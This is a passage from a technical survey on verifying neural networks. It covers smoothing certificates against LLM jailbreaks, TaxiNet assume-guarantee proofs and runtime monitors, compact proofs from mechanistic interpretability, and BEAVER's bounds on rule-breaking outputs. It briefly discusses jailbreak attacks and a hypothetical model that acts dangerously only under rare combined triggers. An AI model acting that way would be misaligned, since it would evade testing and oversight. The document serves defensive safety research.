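Other researchers have adapted the vote to text. SmoothLLM, which Robey (2025) describes in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, makes several copies of a prompt, randomly alters each one, and combines the model's responses. It reduced the success rate of two attacks to nearly zero.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) derives a certificate by removing tokens at random instead of adding noise. A 100-token prompt illustrates the basic principle. If each copy keeps ten randomly chosen tokens and an attacker has replaced five of the 100, 58% of the copies contain none of the replaced tokens, so the attack can change at most 42% of the votes. A label with 95% of the original vote would keep at least 53% and still win. But if the attacker has replaced 20 tokens, fewer than 10% of the copies are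 unaffected and there is no guarantee. Keeping fewer tokens makes the vote harder to attack, but ten tokens out of 100 are often too few to show what the user is asking for.

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) offers a general theory for defences of this kind and a method that also works on closed models. It is reasonable to call such a defence "guaranteed" only if the assumptions about how far the attacker can alter the prompt are also stated.

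Long responses are also hard to certify because two useful answers are rarely identical, so there may be no majority. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, address this with an oracle, a classifier that labels each response harmful or harmless. The vote is then between these two labels, and the certificate holds if the oracle's error rate stays below a known limit. They also calculate that 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples than usual are enough, with little loss, which matters because the model must write a whole response for every sample. But the guarantee now depends on a second model, and measuring that model's error rate requires people to agree on which responses are harmful.

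### Conformal guarantees

Conformal prediction is another statistical method that does not use a model's inner workings. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues set out the framework in a 2005 book. The original form was too slow for neural networks, as *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) recounts, but a faster version called inductive conformal prediction solved this.

The version that needs less computation sets aside, say, 99 examples with known answers and scores how badly the model's output fits each right answer. The 90th smallest score becomes the threshold. For a new input, the method returns every label whose score is at or below the threshold. If the new example and the 99 others are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the score of its right label is equally likely to take any place among the 100, so the returned set contains that label at least 90% of the time. *Beyond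 Accuracy* (2026) notes that exchangeability is the only assumption.

A verifier can use the same method by taking the quantity that the property limits as the score. For example, Bollig's small network is supposed to return the larger of two inputs to within 0.1. A verifier could draw 999 random pairs of inputs between 0 and 10, record the network's error on each, and use the 950th smallest error as a bound that holds for a new random pair with at least 95% probability. That bound would usually be below 0.1, because fewer than 4% of pairs violate the property, but it would not protect against an attacker who deliberately chooses one of those pairs.

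Smoothing, like conformal prediction, gives a statistical guarantee, but its randomness comes from noise that the defender draws. The certificate covers every change within the radius, including any an attacker would choose. Conformal prediction requires the inputs themselves to be random, so its guarantee fails without warning when future inputs do not resemble past ones.

Some recent work combines the two to avoid the computation that sampling requires. *RRISE* trains a model to estimate the certified radius, so that a new image no longer needs thousands of noisy copies. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes substitute certificates that take little compute and carry a marginal guarantee, which limits the error rate across all inputs but not for any particular one. An attacker who finds inputs with false certificates may still be able to exploit them.

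## TaxiNet: proving a system safe by dividing it into parts

Unlike the statistical methods above, compositional verification divides a system into parts. Most of the proof covers the parts that are easy to model, so the network only has to meet a much simpler condition.

A well-studied example is an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. A camera takes a picture, and a neural network called TaxiNet uses it to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and the line. A controller turns the estimates into steering commands, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes another picture. TaxiNet has 24 layers, and its input is a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) sets safety requirements for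 the whole system, which are that the aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and its heading within 35 degrees of it.

### No formula for a runway

The inputs of the ACAS Xu networks were distances, angles and speeds, so a specification could simply list a range for each. TaxiNet's requirements also concern distances and angles, but its inputs are pixels. To prove that the network is accurate, a verifier would need a condition on 216,000 numbers that picks out the images the camera might produce from a given position. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, point out that this would mean defining every image that looks like a runway. (The first author is Sydney Katz, not Guy Katz of Reluplex.)

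The same position can produce very different images, depending on the light, the weather and the skid marks on the ground. Local robustness does not cover this variation because it considers only small changes to each pixel, and a change from noon to dusk is much larger. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is no established way to describe the range of possible real-world images mathematically.

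### A contract for the network

Assume-guarantee reasoning splits the safety proof into two parts. The first shows that the controller and the aircraft are safe together if the network's estimates meet some condition, and the second shows that the estimates meet it. If both parts hold, the whole system is safe.

Suppose the aircraft is e metres from the centre line, the network estimates this distance as ê, and the controller corrects half of the estimated error at each step:

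```
e' = e − 0.5·ê         (position after the step)
|ê − e| ≤ δ            (assumption about the network)
```

Since e' equals 0.5·e − 0.5·(ê − e), it follows that

```
|e'| ≤ 0.5·|e| + 0.5·δ
```

If |e| and δ are both at most 8, the right-hand side is also at most 8. An aircraft that starts within 8 metres of the line is therefore still within 8 metres after one step, and so after any number of steps. If δ = 1 and the aircraft starts 8 metres from the line, the limit on its error falls to 4.5 metres after one step, then 2.75, then 1.875, and approaches 1.

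This proof would be the same for a network with a billion parameters, because the only fact it uses about the network is δ. The network also has to be accurate only when the aircraft is within 8 metres of the line, since the proof shows that the aircraft never goes farther than that.

However, δ has to cover the worst error, not a typical one. TaxiNet's average position error on 11,108 test images was 1.185 metres, but this average does not limit the error on the next image. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, consider a formal proof of such a condition infeasible because the network is complex and nobody can model the camera and its surroundings precisely. Researchers have instead tried measuring the errors, monitoring the estimates during operation, and replacing the camera with something a verifier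 can analyse.

### Measured errors and a model checker

In their closed-loop study, Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and TaxiNet with a table of measured error rates. They divided the position into five bands and the heading into three, then counted how often the network put each test image into the right one. These are the results for heading:

| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right | Images |
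|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% | 7,035 |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% | 2,101 |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% | 1,972 |

The table, together with simple rules for the controller and the aircraft's motion, gives a system that moves between a few states with known probabilities. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, can then calculate the chance that the aircraft ever breaks a requirement. This took less than 0.1 seconds on a laptop for 30 steps. The size of the calculation depends on the number of bands, not the number of parameters in the network, so the method would work for a network of any size.

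If the aircraft is on the line and pointing straight ahead, the published error rates imply a 39% chance that the controller turns it anyway. Over five steps, the published model gives the aircraft about a 7% chance of leaving the taxiway or turning too far. Much of this risk may come from the coarseness of the model, in which a single wrong turn moves the aircraft into the next band.

The researchers also tested a guard, a set of rules that use the activity of neurons in TaxiNet's last layers to identify pictures likely to produce a bad estimate. When a rule matches, the system discards the picture and takes another. The guard accepted 82.1% of the images, and on those the network's accuracy rose from 70% to 76% for heading and from 62% to 66% for position. PRISM calculated lower error probabilities with the guard than without it, and a very low probability that repeated rejections would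 force the system to abort. The model assumes that each picture is independent of the last, though in reality a problem that spoils one picture will often spoil the next.

The guarantee assumes that the test images are independent samples from the conditions the aircraft will meet, and that those conditions do not change. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) relaxes this slightly by analysing Boeing's bright and dark images separately. Using a single table for both amounts to choosing the lighting at random at every step, although a dark taxiway usually stays dark.

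The error rates are also only estimates. Păsăreanu and colleagues used another tool to calculate confidence intervals, but it could not finish within two hours for horizon settings above 4. The calculation ignored any error that never occurred in the test data. For example, none of the 398 images from the far left led to an estimate on the right, but that result is compatible with a true error rate of about 0.75%.

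### Deriving the contract automatically

In their work on assumption generation, Păsăreanu and colleagues instead calculate what the network must do to keep the system safe, without analysing the camera or the network itself. They model the controller and the aircraft as a finite set of states and first check that they would be safe with perfect estimates. An algorithm then works backwards from the unsafe states and marks every state in which the estimates can no longer prevent an error. The sequences of estimates that avoid the marked states form the weakest assumption. They prove that a perception system satisfies this assumption if and only if the complete system is safe.

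An onboard program cannot check a condition about the aircraft's true position, because the aircraft relies on the network to find that position. The researchers therefore also derive a stricter condition that depends only on the network's estimates, so a small program can check it as they arrive.

In the example above, suppose the aircraft starts within 2 metres of the line. Each estimate ê moves it by −0.5·ê. If the estimates so far add up to S, the aircraft is between −2 − S/2 and 2 − S/2. Both ends are within 8 metres of the line exactly when S is between −12 and 12, so the monitor only has to keep a running total. If a faulty network reported 2 metres at every step, the total would reach 12 after six steps, and the monitor would reject the seventh estimate.

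This guarantee holds however bad the network is, but it depends heavily on the model of the aircraft's motion. If wind could push the aircraft by up to 0.1 metres per step, the range of possible positions would grow by 0.1 metres at each end with each step. After 60 steps it would be 16 metres wide, and from then on the monitor would have to reject every estimate. Păsăreanu and colleagues mention that other sensors could supply the true position. A moving aircraft also needs a safe action to take when the monitor rejects an estimate, and a monitor that intervenes too often is useless. The researchers therefore use TaxiNet's measured error rates to estimate how often a violation would occur.

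### Replacing the camera with an image generator

Katz and colleagues replaced the camera with a second neural network. To steer a simulated Cessna along a runway at 5 metres per second, they used a smaller network than Boeing's. This steering network takes greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels, or 128 numbers.

They collected 10,000 of these images from a flight simulator and trained a generator to imitate them. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that stand for everything else that varies, such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible. Connecting the generator to the steering network gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128. A box, meaning a range for each of the four inputs, then covers every image the generator can produce, and verifiers can handle that kind of specification.

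To check the whole loop, Katz and colleagues divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells and did the following for each one:

1. A verifier computed the smallest and largest steering angles that any state in the cell could produce, for any values of the two extra inputs.
2. The equations of motion turned these angles into a region that contains every possible next state.
3. Every cell that overlaps this region became a possible successor.

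A cell is safe if no chain of successors leads off the runway, whose edges are 10 metres from the centre. The proof covers aircraft that start anywhere on the runway with a reasonably small heading error. If the initial heading is within 10 degrees of the centre line, the aircraft also reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. The analysis was inconclusive for cells in which the aircraft is near an edge and pointing outwards. In most of those cells, the aircraft probably leaves the runway.

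The theorem covers only images the generator can produce, which may differ from those the camera takes. To gauge the difference, Katz and colleagues measured the distance from each training image to the closest image the generator can produce. But all the training images came from the same 200-metre stretch of runway, and the researchers left other weather and times of day for future work. They also narrowed the range of the two extra inputs from ±1 to ±0.8 because the generator produced flawed images near the limits. This was sensible, but it means the researchers partly chose which inputs the proof covers.

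The bounds in this method are loose too, as the running example shows. Suppose e is between 7 and 8 metres and δ = 1, so the estimate is between 6 and 9. The method treats these ranges as unrelated, so it puts the next position between 7 − 4.5 = 2.5 and 8 − 3 = 5. The true range is 3 to 4.5, because a large estimate goes with a large error. Rounding outwards to whole cells of one metre gives 2 to 5, which is twice the true width, and the next step starts from this wider range.

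Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, reduce both kinds of error. They combine the equations of motion with the network, so the analysis tracks how position and steering depend on each other. They also join several steps of the loop into one larger network, which reduces rounding. On the taxiing problem, the older method's final set of reachable states was 175% larger than theirs.

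They also analysed an emergency braking system that uses convolutional and transformer layers. Its images have about 3,072 values, 24 times as many as TaxiNet's. The new method could prove some starting states safe, while the older one could not prove any. However, only a limited number of steps can be joined, because each one adds another copy of the generator and the controller. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that safety with generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world.

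### Small controllers in closed loops

VNN-COMP tests networks in isolation. ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition without a ranking, has a category for neural networks that control physical systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers four tools and 12 benchmarks. The controllers have at most about 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs, so none of them takes camera images as input.

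The tools calculate a region that is certain to contain the system's state at each moment. The table shows how long three of them took to prove a property.

| Task | Neurons in hidden layers | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance from a braking car for 5 s | 5 × 20 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Avoid an obstacle and reach a goal in 6 s, standard training | 2 × 64 | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
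| Same task, robust training | 2 × 64 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Bring a quadrotor to a set height and hold it, 5 s in total | 3 × 64 | 33 s | 3,466 s | not proved |
| Keep to a speed limit while docking a spacecraft, 40 s | 2 × 256 | not proved | no result | not proved |

The two navigation controllers have the same size and task, but CORA took about 180 times as long on the one with standard training. Training for verifiability evidently helps in closed loops too.

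The hardest problems are not those with the largest networks. In one benchmark, the controller has to balance a pole on a cart and makes 500 decisions in ten seconds, each of which can loosen the bounds further. CORA proved the property only after shrinking the range of each of the four starting values to 40% of its original size, which leaves less than 3% of the original region. No tool has solved the spacecraft benchmark, which has simple dynamics but a speed limit that depends nonlinearly on position. The returning tools solved essentially the same problems as in 2025, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some of them.

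The results also depend on assumptions about factors outside the network, such as how a pilot responds and when a controller reacts. One benchmark uses VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that tells pilots to climb or descend. When the aircraft starts at a vertical speed of −22.5 feet per second, it avoids a near-collision if the pilot always picks the middle of the permitted accelerations, but not if the pilot always picks the worst. The fourth tool, immrax, models controllers as reacting continuously instead of at fixed intervals, and it found a violation in a pendulum benchmark that the other three had proved safe.

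Most general tools for verifying physical systems with software do not scale to networks with many parameters, according to *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, a review by Fink, Adiego and colleagues for the particle physics laboratory. The review also describes an alternative to following the system step by step, in which an engineer looks for a safe region that no step can leave, such as the interval from −8 to 8 metres in the running example. Proving that no step can leave the region covers unlimited time. Finding such a region for a large nonlinear network is still a research problem.

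### Linking the two halves of a proof

Even with a suitable contract, the two halves of an assume-guarantee proof are usually done in different software. Proof assistants, which check each step of a formal proof, work well for the surrounding program but badly for networks. *Vehicle*, by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, reports that the largest network verified entirely in a proof assistant has a few hundred neurons. Specialised verifiers can handle much larger networks, but they cannot reason about the rest of the program.

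The safety proof and the network also use different units. The proof may use metres, while the network usually takes numbers rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Daggitt and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect the safety proof to the proof about the network. Their tool, Vehicle, lets a user write the contract once in physical units and then translates it for training, for the verifier Marabou and for the proof assistant Agda.

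Their example is a car on a road 6 metres wide. The crosswind changes by at most 1 unit per time step, and the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25 metres. A proof in Agda shows that the car never leaves the road if the controller meets the following condition whenever its last two sensor readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre:

```
−1.25 < output + 2·(current reading) − (previous reading) < 1.25
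```

Marabou then has to check this condition for a small network with two inputs. These inputs are rescaled readings, so the limit of 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625 in the query. Vehicle does this conversion automatically, which avoids the risk that someone writes slightly different conditions for the two tools. But Vehicle does not supply a missing contract, and a version of this car with a camera would raise the same problem as TaxiNet.

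### Could a large model be verified in pieces?

Boeing's system is easy to divide because only two quantities pass from the network to the controller, and an engineer can say what each should be. A language model has no obvious internal boundary of this kind. GPT-2 small passes 768 numbers per token from each layer to the next, and nobody has a specification for them. All the attention heads in a layer also add their outputs to the same vector, so the right behaviour for one head may depend on what the others do. Daggitt and colleagues describe neural networks as "semantically non-compositional", which suggests that a useful contract for each part may not exist.

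Purely numerical contracts are easy to get. Bound propagation can be seen as assume-guarantee reasoning in which each layer's output range becomes the assumption for the next layer, but these ranges get looser with depth. Ataei's bounds for single GPT-2 heads are a step towards verifying a language model in pieces. However, each bound assumes that the head's inputs stay within a certain region, so a full proof would also have to show that the earlier layers keep them there.

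Cai and colleagues' experiments suggest that cutting a network in the wrong place can loosen the bounds. They got tighter bounds by joining parts together, because each cut had discarded information about how the parts depend on each other. A good place to cut is one where a few well-understood quantities carry nearly everything that matters. Whether training creates such places inside a large model is an empirical question. That question is one reason to base proofs on the mechanisms a model has learned.

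## Compact proofs: using an understanding of a model to shorten its proof

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a trained network's weights, which algorithm it has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used this kind of understanding of a small transformer to prove how accurate it is.

Gross and colleagues trained transformers to return the largest of K whole numbers. In the main experiment, K is 4 and the numbers run from 0 to 63. Each model has about 8,300 parameters and one layer, with a single attention head, no layer normalisation, and no feed-forward network after the attention. They trained 151 of these models from different random starting points, with an average accuracy of 99.92%.

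### An average over every input

The property is a lower bound b on accuracy over the whole input space:

```
(number of inputs answered correctly) / 64^4  ≥  b
```

Unlike a proof of local robustness, this theorem covers all 16,777,216 inputs, but it allows the model to get some of them wrong (up to about 839,000 if b = 0.95). The specification is unusually easy to write because the correct answer is simply the largest of four numbers.

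The obvious proof, brute force, runs the model on every input and counts the correct answers. It gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. The bound b = 0 is true of any model and requires no computation. Gross and colleagues looked for proofs between these extremes, measuring a proof's length by the computation needed to obtain b.

### What the attention head does

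The models use a simple algorithm. A number's attention score rises steadily with its size and hardly depends on its position or on the number in the last position, which supplies the query. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. If the input contains 50, 49 and two much smaller numbers, 50 gets about 77% of the attention and 49 gets nearly all the rest. The head copies whatever it attends to into the output, so the model outputs 50. Copying is unreliable only for the smallest numbers, up to about 6, and very few inputs consist entirely of those.

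A proof can use this structure to cover many inputs with one check. Take the input 10, 20, 50, 30 and some wrong answer. Multiplying out the weighted average, as in Ataei's method for GPT-2 heads, gives a sum with one term per position, and the model prefers 50 to the wrong answer if the sum is negative. Suppose 10 contributes 1, 20 contributes 3, and the other two positions together contribute −8:

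```
10, 10, 50, 30:    1 + 1 − 8  =  −6
20, 20, 50, 30:    3 + 3 − 8  =  −2
10, 20, 50, 30:    1 + 3 − 8  =  −4
```

The last sum is the average of the first two, so it is negative whenever they both are. The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. There are about 87,000 such combinations. For each one, the program tries different numbers of repeats and assumes the worst order, because position has a slight effect.

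The program counts an input as correct only if all the simpler inputs related to it pass, and counts the rest as wrong, even those the model gets right. This proves an average accuracy of at least 95.3% with about 34 million operations, four million times fewer than brute force.

For any weights, the program provably returns a number that is at most the model's real accuracy. If the explanation of how a model works were wrong, the bound would be poor but still valid. Gross and colleagues could therefore reuse the same argument for all 151 models and repeat only the calculation.

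### Shorter proofs, weaker bounds

They tried 102 proof strategies. The table shows some of them, with the bound averaged over the 151 models and the number of operations rounded to a power of two.

| Strategy | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat all numbers well below the largest as one group | 2 million | 70.2% |
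| Also reduce the attention scores to their main pattern | 4 million | 67.5% |
| Same, but bound the remainder without multiplying the matrices out | 2 million | 31.6% |

Always answering 63 would be right 6.1% of the time, so even the last bound shows that the model has learned something. The final two rows save no computation on a model this small, but they matter because parts of the calculation grow more slowly as the model gets bigger. Gross and colleagues could not shorten the part of the proof that covers the copying step by much.

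The shorter proofs lose much of their accuracy because they bound several parts of the model separately. Accounting for some of what these parts share raised the bound in the third row from 34.9% to 70.2%.

The method saves the most computation over brute force when inputs are longer. For K = 20 there are about 10^36 possible inputs, and brute force would take roughly 2^70 times the computation that trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The three-number strategy proved an average accuracy of at least 88.4% in under two minutes. The bounds for K = 5 and K = 10 were 94.1% and 91.4%.

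For practical assurance, however, random testing does nearly as well on this property, since 3,000 correct answers in a row would put the error rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Gross and colleagues used sampling to estimate the true accuracy of the models with larger K, which was 99.5% for K = 20. Their proof gives a certain result instead of a statistical one and identifies inputs that the model is sure to get right, but the accuracy it guarantees is much lower.

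"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" presents compact proofs mainly as a way to judge how good an explanation of a model is. An explanation that leaves out something important will produce either a long proof or a weak bound. The results support this use, at least on the models tested. Among proofs that reduced the attention scores to a single pattern, the bounds were tighter for models whose scores were closer to a single pattern.

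### Errors with no structure

An explanation of a model never accounts for every weight. In these models, one pattern, "larger numbers get higher scores", dominates the attention scores. In the model that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, this pattern has a strength of 7,440, and the next strongest has 15. After they removed the main patterns from each of the four matrices that produce the scores, what remained looked like random noise.

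This noise is harmless because it changes the difference between two scores by at most 1.85, while raising a number by 1 adds about 7 in the same units. But calculating the 1.85 requires multiplying the four noisy matrices together, which a short proof has to avoid. Bounding how far each matrix can stretch a vector and multiplying the four limits gives a bound of 43. A measure of size that is quicker to compute gives 2,732. The scores of 0 and 63 differ by only about 440, so a bound of 2,732 would allow the noise to reverse any comparison, and the proof would fail. Gross and colleagues' best shortcut brought the bound down to 5.7, which was good enough for one layer.

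They call the general problem compounding structureless errors. To see how it grows with depth, suppose a layer has 100 inputs and 100 outputs, and every unexplained weight is either 0.1 or −0.1 in no discernible pattern. If each input is 1 or −1, the sizes of the outputs are:

```
typical:      √100 × 0.1  =  1
worst case:    100 × 0.1  =  10
```

Most of the 100 terms typically cancel, but unless a proof shows that they do, its bound must cover the case where they all have the same sign. That bound is 10 instead of 1 after the first layer, and 100 after the second. After twelve layers, the number in GPT-2 small, the typical size is still about 1, but the worst-case bound is 10^12. Multiplying the twelve matrices together first would keep the bound near 10, but this isn't possible in real networks because they have nonlinear functions between the layers.

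Gross and colleagues suspect that such errors often cancel for no reason that can be explained briefly. This is in tension with their claim that the challenges in proving things about a network are really challenges in understanding it, because a researcher could understand everything the network uses and still have no compact proof that the rest does nothing.

### Other tasks

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied compact proofs to networks that learn to combine two elements of a mathematical group, such as adding hours on a clock or carrying out one shuffle of a deck after another. The task was a good test because two earlier research teams had published explanations of how networks do it that both looked valid but contradicted each other (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025, *Evaluating Explanations*). A proof offers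 a way to choose between rival explanations without relying on which sounds more convincing.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that the proofs for group operations and for a transformer trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic) gave non-vacuous bounds, and that more detailed explanations gave better ones. These tasks are harder than picking the largest number, but they still have exact right answers and small input spaces.

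*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* identifies writing each proof by hand as the main bottleneck for larger models. It proposes deriving proofs from a sparse crosscoder, an auxiliary network that describes a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features shared across layers. This automation could save much labour, but it would not by itself make structureless errors cancel. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate compact proofs highly as a test of explanations, but say that nobody yet knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models. Their praise is not fully independent, since Jaburi worked with Wu and contributed a proof to Gross and colleagues' paper.

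### Attention patterns in BERT-tiny and GPT-2

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from larger models and ask for much less. Interpretability researchers often observe what an attention head does on one sentence. Zhang and colleagues try to show that the observation still holds when every value in the sentence's embeddings changes by up to a small amount ε. They consider three properties:

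- The position that gets the most attention stays the same. A more general version covers the top k positions.
- A chosen set of positions keeps at least a stated share of the attention.
- The entropy of the attention weights, which measures how widely the head spreads its attention, stays within a stated range.

Softmax never changes the order of the scores, so for the first property the verifier can skip it and check whether any other position's score can exceed that of the top-scoring position. Zhang and colleagues write the difference between two scores as a quadratic function of the input changes and bound it directly, which accounts for how the query and the keys vary together.

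They applied this to two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small that Wang and colleagues had identified as "duplicate-token heads", which attend to an earlier copy of the current word. The test used 60 sentences in which a name appears twice. With ε = 0.0005, head 10 had a certificate for all 60 sentences and head 1 for only one. At ε = 0.002, neither head had any. Head 10 also showed the expected behaviour on all 60 unaltered sentences, while head 1 showed it on only 36. Ordinary inspection therefore gave some hint of the difference between the heads, which Zhang and colleagues describe as invisible to such inspection.

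The next table compares the share of cases certified with the share that survived a strong attack, for attention patterns and for the models' final answers.

| What stays the same | ε | Certified | Survived attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top attention position, GPT-2 small, first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% |
| Same, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% |
| Same, second layer of GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% |
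| Sentiment label, BERT-tiny (4.4 million parameters) | 0.002 | 95% | 98% |
| Most likely next token, GPT-2 small | 0.001 | 92% | 96% |
| Same | 0.002 | 40% | 90% |

The next-token results rest partly on sampling, so they are not proofs. If they were, they would be a large advance on TinyBERT, the biggest pretrained model in the earlier work on whole transformers. Beyond the first layer, Zhang and colleagues approximate the preceding layers as linear around the original input. To set a limit on the error of that approximation, they estimate it from at most a few dozen random changes and multiply by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, an attack overturned two of the certificates for GPT-2, so they raised the factor to 2. No attack then succeeded in 450 checks of the models' final answers. This is decent evidence that the certificates are usually right, but Zhang and colleagues go further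 and call all of them sound.

A fully proved limit on the error is available, and it shows why they preferred an estimate. On a small four-layer transformer with ε = 0.005, they compared the two:

| Layers passed through | Proved limit | Sampled estimate, with safety factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15 | 0.0046 |
| 2 | 10.74 | 0.013 |
| 3 | 124.68 | 0.061 |

The proved limit grows about tenfold with each layer, much like the worst case in the calculation above, and after three layers it is about 2,000 times the estimate.

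Some published figures raise a more basic doubt. In GPT-2's first layer with ε = 0.005, the method certifies in 85.4% of cases that the most-attended position keeps at least a fifth of the attention, but the attack left this property intact in only 44.8% of them. A correct certificate rules out a successful attack, so either many of these certificates are false or the two percentages measure different things. Sampling can't explain the discrepancy, because the paper describes its first-layer results as fully analytical.

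The certified regions are also tiny. With ε between 0.001 and 0.002, they extend only 3 to 7% of the way to the nearest other token, so they contain no text except the original sentence. For BERT-tiny, Zhang and colleagues also tried a region built from five paraphrases of a sentence. It was up to 3,500 times as wide and separated two heads that had looked identical in the small region. Its certificates still concern a head's attention pattern, which can stay the same while the model's answer changes.

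### Estimates instead of worst cases

Gross and colleagues suggest getting around structureless errors by replacing worst-case bounds with "typical-case heuristic guarantees". The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center, which funded their project. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set it out in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). A heuristic argument estimates a quantity by treating its parts as unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection. In the example with 100 unexplained weights per output, treating the signs as independent would give an estimated typical size of 1 at both the first and twelfth layers.

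These estimates are defeasible, meaning that a further argument can overturn them. If a researcher noticed that the signs in one layer matched those in the next, they would have to revise the estimate up or down. A correctly proved bound, by contrast, stays true even if new information leads to a tighter one.

An estimate is therefore not a guarantee, which matters most when someone is looking for exceptions. In the example, one pattern of inputs for each output matches the signs of all 100 weights and gives a value of 10. It is one of about 10^30 patterns, so it barely affects an average over random inputs, but an attacker who can read the weights can construct it immediately. Training could also produce a connection that nobody has noticed, and presuming independence would then give a wrong answer with high confidence.

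Estimates may still be worth accepting, because for a deep network the alternative may be a bound of 10^12, which gives no information. Estimates could also give probabilities for events too rare to find by testing. Suppose a model does something dangerous only when three internal conditions hold together, and each holds for one input in 10,000. If the conditions are independent, the chance is one in a trillion, and random testing would almost never reveal the behavior. But if the same unusual prompt triggers all three, the real chance could be as high as one in 10,000, and an estimate that assumed independence would be too low by a factor of 100 million.

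## BEAVER: bounding the probability that a language model breaks a rule

BEAVER is a verifier that computes a lower and an upper bound on the probability that a language model's answer to a given prompt obeys a given rule. The bounds are certain but apply to only one prompt at a time, whereas heuristic estimates cover many inputs at once without certainty. Wadhwa and colleagues released BEAVER in December 2025 and have since revised it. They have run it on models with up to 70 billion parameters.

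BEAVER can handle such large models because it never analyses the weights. The verifiers for transformers had to carry a whole region of possible inputs through every layer. BEAVER works with a single fixed prompt, so it can run the model normally and read off the probability of each next token. The only uncertainty is which tokens the software will draw, and the possible draws form a tree. The size of that tree depends on the vocabulary and the length of the answer, not on the number of parameters, so a larger model only makes each run slower.

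### Growing the tree

The tree starts from an empty answer, and each branch adds one token. The probability of a partial answer is the product of the probabilities along its path. BEAVER repeats these steps:

1. Pick the unresolved answer with the highest probability.
2. If it is unfinished, run the model once (a forward pass) and add a branch for each possible next token.
3. If it is finished, check it against the rule. A valid answer adds its probability to the lower bound, and a violation subtracts its probability from the upper bound.
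4. Stop when every unresolved answer has a probability of at most ε, the chosen tolerance, or when the budget runs out.

BEAVER applies branch and bound to text. The lower and upper bounds start at 0 and 1 and are valid at every step, so a user can stop at any time.

Suppose a prompt asks for a command that lists files, and the rule forbids `rm` (delete), `chmod` (change permissions) and `/etc/passwd` (a system file). At some point, finished valid answers hold 0.5 of the probability and violations hold 0.2. Unfinished answers hold the other 0.3, so the probability of a valid answer lies between 0.5 and 0.8. The likeliest unfinished answer is `ls -la`, with probability 0.2, and one forward pass splits it up:

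```
answer ends here    0.2 × 0.60  =  0.12    valid
/etc/passwd         0.2 × 0.25  =  0.05    violation
.                   0.2 × 0.15  =  0.03    unresolved

lower bound:  0.5 + 0.12  =  0.62
upper bound:  0.8 − 0.05  =  0.75
```

The gap of 0.13 is the 0.03 left from this branch plus the 0.1 on other unfinished answers.

### Rules that allow early pruning

In the example, BEAVER could discard a branch as soon as `/etc/passwd` appeared, because no later token can undo the violation. The rule is prefix-closed, meaning that if a text obeys it, every beginning of that text does too. A rule that the answer must be a date such as 2024-10-15 is not prefix-closed, because "2024" breaks it but the full date obeys it. Discarding the branch at "2024" would wrongly lower the upper bound. A user can often make such a rule prefix-closed by requiring only that the text could still become a valid date.

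The original version of BEAVER required prefix-closed rules. The current one accepts any rule that a program can decide on finished answers, and prunes early only where the rule allows it. In a toy version of the file-listing task, Wadhwa and colleagues needed eight forward passes to reach the interval from 0.58 to 0.91. Early pruning would have saved three of those passes and lowered the upper bound to 0.83.

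Some rules are prefix-closed only because of how they are defined. For toxicity, Wadhwa and colleagues count an answer as a violation if Detoxify, a small classifier, scores any prefix of it at 0.5 or higher. An answer that quotes an insult in order to reject it could therefore count as a violation even if the full text would score below 0.5.

### How many expansions a proof needs

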